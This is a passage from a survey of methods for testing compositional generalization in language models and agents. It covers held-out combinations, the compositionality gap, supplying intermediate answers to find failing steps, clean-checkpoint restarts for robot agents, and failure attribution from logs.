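Pretrained language models do much better on the old benchmarks but still fail some splits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each benchmark. They first trained the models to imitate correct outputs, then added reinforcement learning that gave a reward only when the whole output was correct. This table gives accuracy on the held-out combinations.

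| Split | Llama, imitation | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" in new combinations | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| SCAN, longer outputs than in training | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

When models trained only by imitation made mistakes, they often reused a structure that was common in training. Training with rewards made this less frequent and improved the first answer, but when the models were allowed many attempts, both kinds of model did about equally well. So the imitation-only models could often produce the right combination but were more likely to produce a familiar one.

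*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with skills instead of words. Qwen3-4B was trained to carry out operations on lists, search trees and other data structures. In a single-step task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might then have to delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, ending with [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps gave little or no improvement on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on composed tasks improved performance on both kinds of task.

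The contrast was greatest when the model had to solve several branches separately and then merge them. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single steps, but the version trained only on those quickly fell to almost zero as the composed problems grew. He and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both versions and checked every answer exactly, so this is good evidence that a model can learn the parts without being able to combine them. Their pilot study with tool-calling tasks gave similar but preliminary results.

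A deployed agent's *harness*, the program that manages the model's inputs and tools, may help it combine what it knows. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The most successful harness kept the long input outside the model and let the model write code that passed short pieces to fresh copies of itself. With this harness, results on the long tasks closely followed those in training, while the model alone improved less.

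The harness worked because each copy received a small task it could already do, even when the whole task was new. So an examiner who tests the bare model may find a composition failure that the deployed agent doesn't have. If a developer moves a model from a good harness to a poor one, the deployed agent may also fail at combinations it handled in testing.

### When the training data are unknown

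Holding out combinations works only if the examiner knows what the model was trained on. Fu and Liu could keep a combination out of their own training data, but not out of the text that other developers had used to pretrain the models. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. It weakens the evidence from passes more than the evidence from failures, because prior exposure to the combination could explain a pass but not a failure.

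Xu and colleagues propose a test in which the model sees all 16 possible strings of four letters, where each letter has two possible values, and a 4-by-4 grid for each string. Each letter controls four squares of the grid. The model has to write a program that reproduces all 16 grids, and it scores 100 if the program treats each letter separately and 0 if it lists every case. When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini scored 95.7. When each letter controlled four randomly chosen squares, it scored 0.7 because its programs listed nearly every case. Those programs were still almost always correct.

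The letters are equally independent in both versions, so o3-mini recognised the structure in a tidy layout but missed it in an untidy one. But this test measures whether a model can discover how a task divides into parts, not whether it can combine parts it already knows. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Another solution is to teach the model invented facts, since no earlier text can have combined them. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, did this with several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. An examiner who tested only pairs of invented facts would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't combine facts without written reasoning.

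Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small model from scratch so that they could control everything it saw. The training data described an artificial world with 200 entities and 20 kinds of relation. They tested whether the model could combine facts, as in inferring from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but it saw combinations of only 95% of the facts. Its accuracy on combinations of the other 5% stayed near zero.

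Venuto and Venuto then added copies of the single facts, shifted to the place in the input where the second fact of a combination would come. They added no new combinations, but the model eventually got all the held-out ones right. When they left out the shifted copies of the 95%, the improvement disappeared. This model could recall a fact in one position but not use it in another. A component test checks a fact in only one position, so passing it doesn't show that the model can use the fact wherever a longer task needs it. The result comes from a tiny model in an artificial world, and larger models may store facts differently.

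### The compositionality gap

For most models, the examiner can't control the training data and has to test the parts directly. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with the GPT-3 family, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They asked each model the whole question and both of its sub-questions. The *compositionality gap* is

(questions with every part right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every part right).

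If a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 80 questions but gets the whole question wrong for 32 of them, its gap is 32/80, or 40%. Press and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models answered more sub-questions correctly but did not have a smaller gap.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. Its tasks included finding the capital of the country where a park is located and giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. On four such tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, with none between the 70-billion and 405-billion models.

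The gap was smaller for models that reason before answering, at 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between those two.

The gap also varied by type of question. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, it ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks, so a single figure is little help in predicting how a model will do on a different kind of combination.

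### Checking the parts twice

A model may get a sub-question right once by luck and then miss the same fact inside a longer question. The compositionality gap counts this as a composition failure. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, reduce such errors with a *double-gate protocol*. Take the question of which came first, the telephone or powered flight:

1. The examiner asks for each date in several different wordings. The model has to answer correctly and consistently.
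2. The examiner asks each sub-question separately, in the form the whole question needs. The model has to get all of them right.
3. Only then does the whole question count. The failure rate is the share of these qualifying questions that the model gets wrong.

Yu and colleagues built a test of 390 questions from 79 historical facts. The questions ask the model to put events in order, pick out events that came after a given one, or find events within a certain period. Each question requires 2 to 11 facts. They call this number the depth, but it isn't the number of sequential steps, because the model can recall the dates in any order.

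The tests covered open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the fact questions. The protocol excluded them because their failures would have been mostly factual. Three other models had factual stability similar to one another's but very different results on questions that needed two facts.

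| Model | Stable answers on single facts | Qualifying questions | Whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 12% |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 47% |

These samples are small. If DeepHermes and Qwen3 were equally likely to fail, DeepHermes would account for all nine of their failures only about once in 1,000 times, so that difference is probably real. Qwen2.5 failed three questions and Qwen3 none, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Random guessing would give the wrong order half the time, so DeepHermes did hardly better than chance on events it could date correctly, even though the events in each pair were more than 50 years apart.

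Yu and colleagues suggest that the models' training explains the difference. DeepHermes had learned to imitate written reasoning, while Qwen3 had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. But the two models also started from different base models. In a controlled comparison, Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 on the same questions in different ways. On questions with four facts, the original failed 70% of the time, the copy that imitated written reasoning failed 77%, and the copy that learned from rewards failed 25%. Their factual stability stayed between 85% and 89%. This supports the claim that a model can get much better at combining facts while its knowledge of them barely changes. The improvement was mostly limited to questions like those in training, and on questions with eight facts the failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%.

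Checking for stable answers removed 15–44% of the questions that would have qualified on sub-questions alone. Without this check, the overall failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. Some failures counted in the ordinary compositionality gap are therefore failures of memory rather than combination, though in these models the error was modest.

The protocol can still count a faulty test as a composition failure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 70 to scoring or formatting. Some of the questions may be faulty too. One of the paper's examples asks which of four events occurred between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. By the paper's description, only one event should fit, but both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis do.

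### Writing out the reasoning

In the main test, Yu and colleagues limited the models to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3 could reason at length, it corrected 13 of 18 earlier failures on questions with about four facts, 7 of 10 with about six, and 3 of 4 with about eight. Its failure rates at these three levels fell from between 57% and 92% to between 19% and 29%. The limit on reasoning therefore caused most of these failures, rather than a fixed inability to combine the facts.

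Studies of models' internal activations suggest why this helps. A Transformer processes its input through a series of layers, so to answer a two-step question it has to find the intermediate answer early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises evidence that models often find the intermediate answer but don't use it. Venuto and Venuto describe an experiment in which researchers copied a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the model could process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the failed questions. Writing down the intermediate answer has a similar effect, because the model then reads it as new input and can start the second lookup from the first layer.

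Long reasoning didn't solve every type of question. Qwen3 failed only 4% of the ordering questions but 53% of those about which event came after another. Here too, flawed questions may explain some of the failures. The published example, about which of four events happened after Magna Carta, has more than one correct answer, since both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press came later.

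### Frontier models without written reasoning

The best models can now combine two or three facts without a written chain of thought (CoT). In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, and no model did much better than chance with four steps.

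Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contained no useful information, but they gave the model more room to compute before it had to answer. Without them, it scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. An examiner who saw it fail only on the plain questions would have underestimated its ability to combine steps.

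In September 2026, Subramani found a large improvement in multi-hop reasoning (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, 2026). He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning allowed. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. In one group of prompts, the model had to work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani identified the city in increasingly indirect ways.

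| How the prompt identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra also scored 100% on a prompt that led from a country's flag to its national drink, then to a grain, then to a physicist. So for the best model, the gap has closed on some short chains of familiar facts, even without written reasoning, but not on longer ones. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the additional step and not from a missing fact. But Subramani didn't report testing the facts separately, and 24 hand-written prompts are too few to show where the limit lies in general.

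Subramani suggests that Astra benefits from a *looped* design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. This would fit the evidence that ordinary Transformers often compute the intermediate answer too late, but he didn't test the suggestion.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks, with 43 benchmarks and 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. An examiner looking for the failing step in a model's written reasoning therefore can't assume that every step appears there.

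### Right answers without the parts

A model can sometimes answer a two-step question without working out the intermediate answer. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because that country often appears in text about her or is a common answer to questions about the Olympics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Even on the remaining questions, success depended heavily on the kind of intermediate answer the model had to find.

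Greenblatt designed his questions so that guessing would rarely work. Each type had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same was true of the intermediate answers. He combined unrelated facts that few texts mention together, such as an element's atomic number and the winner of a Nobel Prize in a particular year. He also avoided phrases that immediately suggest their answer. For a model, "the 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question that starts with that phrase has one fewer step than it appears to.

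When the facts come from documents, the examiner can check for shortcuts by leaving some of the documents out. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) removed every question that their models could answer from an incomplete set of documents. They translated the remaining 1,312 questions into four other languages and also tested some of the sub-questions separately. One question was what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other describes her career.

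Despite the filter, Gemma-3-27B often answered the whole question correctly after failing to name the person. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, 33% of its correct answers followed such a failure. Meng and colleagues then measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer depended on each document. In these cases, the document that named the person accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. The model was therefore using the information even though it failed the component test, and an examiner who relied on that test would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

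They also report that up to 18% of wrong answers came from questions on which the model had answered both sub-questions correctly. This is a share of all the questions the model got wrong, so it isn't the compositionality gap, which is calculated only over questions for which the model knew both parts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in its middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually didn't find the director's name. The model had answered both sub-questions correctly in all these cases, so it had both facts, but it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. Its accuracy on a task was only weakly related to which route it took. An examiner therefore can't tell from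 a correct answer whether the model combined the two facts, and shouldn't expect it to manage a combination it has no direct route for.

### Predicting the whole from component scores

If component scores predicted performance on the whole, examiners could skip many expensive composite tasks. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow. Twelve models, two of them in two settings each, completed five component tasks based on these instructions and also wrote a complete plan for each goal. A smaller language model judged whether each plan contained an error serious enough to prevent success, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges 82.5% of the time.

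The table shows how closely the ranking of the 14 model settings on each component task matched their ranking on complete plans, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Component task | Rank correlation with valid plans |
|---|---|
| Put shuffled steps in order | 0.96 |
| Choose the last step | 0.95 |
| Find an incorrect step | 0.93 |
| Write the next step | 0.89 |
| Choose a missing step | 0.85 |

These correlations are high enough to help choose between models, but they don't show that a plan depends on each component. Larger models tend to do better on everything, which would produce high correlations even between tasks that have little in common. Qwen3-8B scored 23.5% on choosing a missing step, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, but 55% of its complete plans were valid. GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps in the original order only 63% of the time, yet 92.1% of its plans were valid. Some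 steps can come in more than one order, so the ordering task was stricter than a valid plan requires.

Models with similar component scores can also differ greatly on the whole task. Two versions of Qwen3-4B found incorrect steps about equally well (49.7% and 49.9%), and the first was slightly better at ordering steps. But only 11.2% of the first version's plans were valid, compared with 57.3% of the second's. Rahmani and colleagues warn that the correlations hold across models, not for individual goals, so a model that correctly orders the steps of a recipe may still write an unusable plan for the same dish.

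*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with small models and artificial tasks. Models that carried out each part reliably could still have trouble choosing the next part and switching to it. Some skills appeared only within a larger task and not in separate tests. The experiments did not establish that knowing how many of the parts a model can carry out improves predictions once the examiner knows how often the model solves the whole task.

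Performance on a whole task can also change when component scores barely do. Rahmani and colleagues repeated their test with 214 sets of wikiHow instructions published in 2026, matched to the earlier ones by subject and length. Average scores for choosing the last step, choosing a missing step and finding an incorrect step fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, while the share of valid plans fell by 16.2 points.

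## Supplying intermediate answers to find the failing step

Component tests examine a step outside the task, where an agent may do better or worse than it does during the task. An examiner can instead keep the task the same and supply correct intermediate results to see how much help the agent needs to succeed. If the robot never reaches the green square, the examiner can put the key in its hand. If the robot then succeeds, it was probably having trouble getting the key. If it still fails, the examiner can open the door as well.

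### The procedure and its controls

The method relies on *milestones*, which are intermediate results that an examiner can check separately. It usually goes like this:

1. A person or a strong model, called the teacher, breaks the task into milestones and works out the correct result for each.
2. The agent attempts the whole task without help.
3. It attempts the same task again with more and more help, and the examiner records the least help with which it succeeds.
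4. The agent also attempts each milestone on its own.

Help can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the step it replaces, so the examiner needs controls. The simplest control is to let the agent try again without help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, collected 35 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all four attempts. In eight new attempts at each, again without help, it solved 16 of them at least once. If those attempts had included hints, the 16 successes would have seemed to come from the hints.

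Other controls change the content of the help. Hints from a different problem show whether any longer prompt would work as well. Placeholder text keeps the wording of the help but removes the values. Wrong answers attached to the correct list of steps show whether the agent uses the values at all.

### Revealing answers from the first step onward

An and colleagues applied the method to six small models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. The first helped version supplies the 7, and the second supplies both the 7 and the 9. The *minimum help level*, k, is the smallest number of supplied answers the model needs to solve the problem. A model that fails with only the 7 but succeeds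 with both the 7 and the 9 has k = 2. If the model needs no help, k is 0, and if no amount of help is enough, they record k as −1.

The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, broke down problems from three benchmarks. An and colleagues kept a problem only if the teacher could solve every version of it that included help, which left 1,448 problems on dates and times, 1,176 on school arithmetic and 773 on harder mathematics. This filter removed 42% of the harder mathematics problems. The remaining ones were probably easier, since Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy was 37% before filtering and 46% after. Without help, the models already solved 78–94% of the school arithmetic problems, which left few failures to diagnose. They solved 18–46% of the problems on dates and times and 25–46% of those on harder mathematics.

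Models can need different amounts of help on the same chain of steps. One group of 61 problems involves converting units of time, doing arithmetic on durations, and converting back. Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% of them alone and the rest with some help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% alone and another 31% with help, and failed the remaining 59% even with every intermediate answer.

To check that the supplied values caused the improvement, An and colleagues took date problems that three of the models had failed alone but solved with help. When placeholders replaced the values, accuracy on these problems fell from 100% to between 8% and 14%, or about 12% on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the values, and a little came from the rewording.

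The help always starts from the first step, so the test doesn't show how the model does with the answer to step 3 but not to steps 1 and 2. The minimum level k marks the *last* step the model can't do, although An and colleagues describe the first k steps as a bottleneck that identifies the earliest point at which reasoning fails. Suppose a model gets steps 1 and 3 of a five-step problem wrong. It still fails with the answers to steps 1 and 2, and first succeeds when it also has the answer to step 3, so k = 3. Counting all three steps as the bottleneck also blames step 2, which the model could do. An examiner can find the first failing step by supplying the correct answers up to some point and asking for the next intermediate answer instead of the final one.

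The other feature is that success on any helped version counts, so each version gives the model another chance to succeed for reasons unrelated to the help. If each version had an independent 12% chance of such a success, as the placeholder result suggests, a problem with four helped versions would have a 40% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because versions of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Still, some problems will seem to have a particular bottleneck only because the model happened to get the corresponding version right. An examiner could reduce this error by requiring the model to keep succeeding as the help increases.

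Supplying intermediate answers can also give away the final answer. In one of the date problems, the model has to find when two people are both free, list the possible meeting slots, count them, and put the count into a required format. With three answers supplied, the model already has the count and only needs to format it. A pass then shows almost nothing about scheduling, and a failure probably comes from a problem with formatting or following instructions. The placeholder control can't detect this, because removing the values also removes the leaked answer.

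Even without these problems, k = 2 on the egg question can mean either a missing part or a composition failure. The examiner has to test the subtraction separately to find out which.

### Crossing help with separate tests

Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of test in a method called OracleLadder. Their teacher model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a list of milestones, or *roadmap*, for each mathematics problem. The model being tested attempts each problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap and the answer to every milestone. It gets eight attempts at each of these three levels, and eight at each milestone on its own. It passes if at least one of the eight attempts succeeds.

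If the model never solves the problem without help, the results lead to one of five diagnoses. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts among six models, out of 354 problems.

| Solves every milestone alone? | Least help that works | Diagnosis | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Roadmap | Failed to plan the route | 25–44 |
| Yes | Roadmap and answers | Failed to carry out a step within the problem | 6–23 |
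| Yes | None | Composition failure | 118–171 |
| No | Roadmap, or roadmap and answers | Lacked a step that the help supplied | 6–15 |
| No | None | Beyond the model's ability | 22–57 |

The models were Qwen3-8B-Base, two further-trained versions of it, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Composition failure was the most common diagnosis for all six, covering 33–48% of the problems.

That share depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts at the whole problem but whose milestones it had each solved at least once, so every problem already looked like a composition failure for one of the models. When they instead chose problems from two other sources only because Qwen3-8B had failed them, just 1 of 73 received this diagnosis. Those problems had about five milestones each instead of two, and the model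 could solve only about a third of the milestones on their own.

The number of milestones affects the label because the model has to pass all of them. When a second teacher wrote longer roadmaps for 39 of the original problems, gpt-oss-20b received the same label on only 22. Eleven problems moved from "composition failure" to "beyond the model's ability", although the model couldn't solve them with any level of help under either roadmap. The effect of the help was more stable than the label. In a comparison on 53 problems, the outcome was the same under both teachers for 83% of problems when the model received only the roadmap, and for 87% when it also received the answers.

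The composition label also covers failures at one untested step. Wang and colleagues leave out the last milestone, which turns the other results into the final answer, because its answer would give the solution away. A model that can do every step except this one will pass every milestone test and still fail at every level of help, so it will appear to have a composition failure when it actually can't do one of the steps.

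The controls show that the roadmap helps because it fits the problem. This table shows how many problems three of the models solved at least once.

| Help | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 161 | 143 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 48 | 163 | 140 |
| General advice on breaking down problems | 60 | 164 | 152 |
| Correct roadmap | 94 | 183 | 169 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 73 | 187 | 160 |
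| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 100 | 194 | 163 |

For Llama, wrong answers removed about half the benefit of the roadmap. Gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek did hardly better with correct answers than with wrong ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Those two models probably worked out the intermediate results themselves. An examiner can't assume that a strong model uses the answers it receives, or that it needed them if it succeeds at the highest level of help.

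### One problem on the ladder

Josef travels 60 km home in an hour and a half, first by train at 50 km/h and then by bike. The distance he cycles in kilometres and his cycling speed in km/h are both whole numbers. How long does he cycle?

If he cycles d kilometres at v km/h, then (60 − d)/50 + d/v = 3/2. This rearranges to (50 − v)(d + 15) = 750, so d + 15 has to divide 750. If he travels partly by train, the possible pairs of distance and speed are (10, 20), (15, 25) and (35, 35), which give cycling times of 30, 36 and 60 minutes.

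A roadmap for this problem has three milestones: write the equation, factor it, and list the pairs. The model then has to convert the pairs to times itself. A model that succeeds with the roadmap alone could do the algebra but hadn't thought of factoring. If it needs the milestone answers but can find each one separately, it made a mistake in a step it can do in isolation. If it still fails when given the three pairs, the remaining work is to divide each distance by its speed.

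Wang and colleagues report how one of the further-trained Qwen models did on this problem. It failed all eight attempts without help and all eight with the roadmap, but succeeded in two of eight with the answers. The teacher had rewritten the roadmap after an audit found it incomplete, and had added a fourth milestone that gave the final answer, so the two successes may not mean that the model had been failing to carry out a step. Wang and colleagues use the problem to illustrate this kind of leak and exclude such repairs from their main results.

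The published answer to the third milestone is also wrong. It lists the pairs (10, 20), (35, 15) and (60, 10), but the last two don't satisfy the equation. A model that relied on them would conclude that Josef might have cycled for 140 minutes or six hours. So the help at the highest level consisted of two correct milestones, a mostly wrong one, and the solution.

### Grading errors that look like composition failures

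When the grader rejects a correct answer at every level of help, the result looks exactly like a composition failure. Wang and colleagues grade with a program that extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to a reference answer. The program almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones. On one problem with a two-part answer, a model gave both parts correctly in all eight attempts and scored zero because the program extracted only the last part. On another, the reference answer was 4884 instead of the correct 49894, so the program marked every correct attempt wrong.

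To estimate how common such errors were, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each model's composition failures. It attributed 22–29% of them to grading or formatting. Without these, composition failures occurred on 24–37% of the 354 problems. This correction is rough, because GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of 20 problems that the researchers' own audit had attributed to grading.

In that audit, two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one of the further-trained Qwen models had not solved at any level of help.

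| Cause of the failure | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap left out a necessary step | 50 |
| Faulty grading or reference answer | 26 |
| Genuine composition failure | 18 |
| Problem too hard for the model | 5 |
| A milestone made no sense on its own | 1 |

Half of these failures, then, came from roadmaps that didn't lead to the answer. The corrected range of 24–37% still includes such failures, because the correction removed only grading and formatting errors.

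Most of the 18 genuine cases didn't hold up either, because the same model solved 11 of them at least once when it tried again, including six without any help. Wang and colleagues then gave another model, Qwen3-8B, the roadmap and all the milestone answers, and graded its work by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective reference answers.

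Qwen3-8B replaced the model that originally failed, which was no longer available, so its successes don't prove that the original model could have combined the steps. But they show that the supplied answers were usually enough for a model of the same size to succeed.

Of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved, one had wrong milestone answers. Qwen3-8B used them and got a wrong result, while gpt-oss-20b detected the contradiction in several attempts and reached the correct answer in seven of eight. The other problem is the only clear composition failure among the 18. Qwen3-8B solved both of its milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers it still failed the whole problem eight times, giving an area of 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. Given the same answers, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts.

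Limits on answer length can cause similar errors. In an earlier version of the test, models had to finish within 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). In a sample of 50 problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this limit before finishing in 54% of its attempts without help. It ranked fifth of the six models by the number of problems solved at any level of help, but second when the limit was four times as high.

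A small pilot with programming problems avoided most of these faults. The milestones were helper functions, and a problem qualified only if every helper passed its own tests and the teacher's complete program passed the tests for the whole task. This ruled out roadmaps that didn't lead to a solution. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5% of its attempts without help, 41% with descriptions of the helpers, and 89% with working helpers. It solved all ten problems at least once with working helpers, so none counted as a composition failure. Ten problems are too few to show that such failures are rare in programming, and the teacher wrote an acceptable roadmap for only 10 of the 31 problems it tried. But the pilot suggests that it's worth checking that a roadmap works before using it to diagnose a model.

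### Starting an agent from a clean checkpoint

For an agent that acts, an intermediate result is usually a state of the environment rather than a number. In a simulator, the examiner supplies it by loading a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the whole state.

Suppose the robot reliably opens the door from a clean checkpoint, where it stands squarely in front of the lock with the key in its hand, but fails in a full run, where it arrives at an angle with the key half out of its grip. Its knowledge of how to open doors is sound in the clean state but not in the state the previous step left. If it fails from both states, it probably can't open doors at all.

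In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household tasks. They trained a robot-control model on separate skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up, and opening a door. For the clean starts, they set the simulator to the moment in a human demonstration when each skill began. The robot picked up the object in 28 of 29 trials, opened the door in all 7, put the object into a container in 11 of 13, and reached its destination in 27 of 35. Across all seven skills tested, it succeeded in 90 of 104 trials, or 87%.

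Rui and colleagues then had an agent call the same skills one after another to complete ten tasks, such as making popcorn and putting shoes on a rack. A vision-language model checked the camera images after each stretch of movement, and the agent could retry or change its plan. Over three runs of each task, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. Average progress ranged from 50% for turning on a radio to zero for hiding Easter eggs. In the one round they analysed in detail, the robot completed 1 of the 10 tasks.

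A robot will complete a smaller share of a longer task even if each step is as reliable as before. The reference plans had between 4 and 26 steps. If each step succeeded independently 87% of the time and a run stopped at the first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of an average plan. If each step succeeded only 77% of the time, the rate for moving to an object, it would complete about 29%. The robot actually completed less than that, even though it could retry. This supports the conclusion that the skills worked less well in the states that earlier steps had left.

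The comparison is inexact. The clean trials relied on the vision-language model's judgement, which people then reviewed, while a person scored progress in the full runs from video and gave no credit for valid alternative plans. There were also few trials. A stricter test would stop a failing run, load a clean state for the next step, and see whether the robot could continue. Rui and colleagues could not do this because their setup could not load such a state during a run.

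Their analysis of the round with one success identifies 130 failed attempts at a skill:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object but failed to grasp, operate or place it | 58 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong object | 37 |
| The robot stopped too far away for the next skill | 35 |

These causes come from the vision-language model's explanations. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and agreed that 20 of 21 reported failures were real, but they didn't check the causes.

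The 35 failures to get close enough show why the examiner's definition of a part matters. If "move to the can" only requires the can to be in sight, the robot may pass and still be unable to pick the can up. In an earlier, otherwise identical round, Rui and colleagues accepted a move once the robot reached the right area. When they instead required the object to be within arm's reach, these failures rose from 23 to 35, because the stricter check caught failures that the looser one had accepted. The robot also made 25 more attempts to move closer, and it turned on the radio, which it had not managed before. Each round included only one run per task, so that success could be luck.

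Clean starts also provide evidence about *unreached steps*, the steps a run never got to. For example, if the robot never finds an Easter egg, the run never gets to the step of hiding it.

### Assigning blame from the log

Often an examiner has only the log of a failed run, with no correct intermediate results to supply and no way to restart the run from the middle. Someone then has to read the log and decide which step caused the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution* and have tried to automate it with language models, mostly for systems where several agents work together.

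Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They identified these errors by reading the runs rather than by correcting steps and checking the outcome. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling 184 failed runs, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

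This result is partly due to the logs, which recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of those failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including inputs and tool use. The table compares how often automatic methods found the failing step in the two studies.

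| Study | Information available | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs, best method | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete record | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete record, with the option to rerun | 33.3% |

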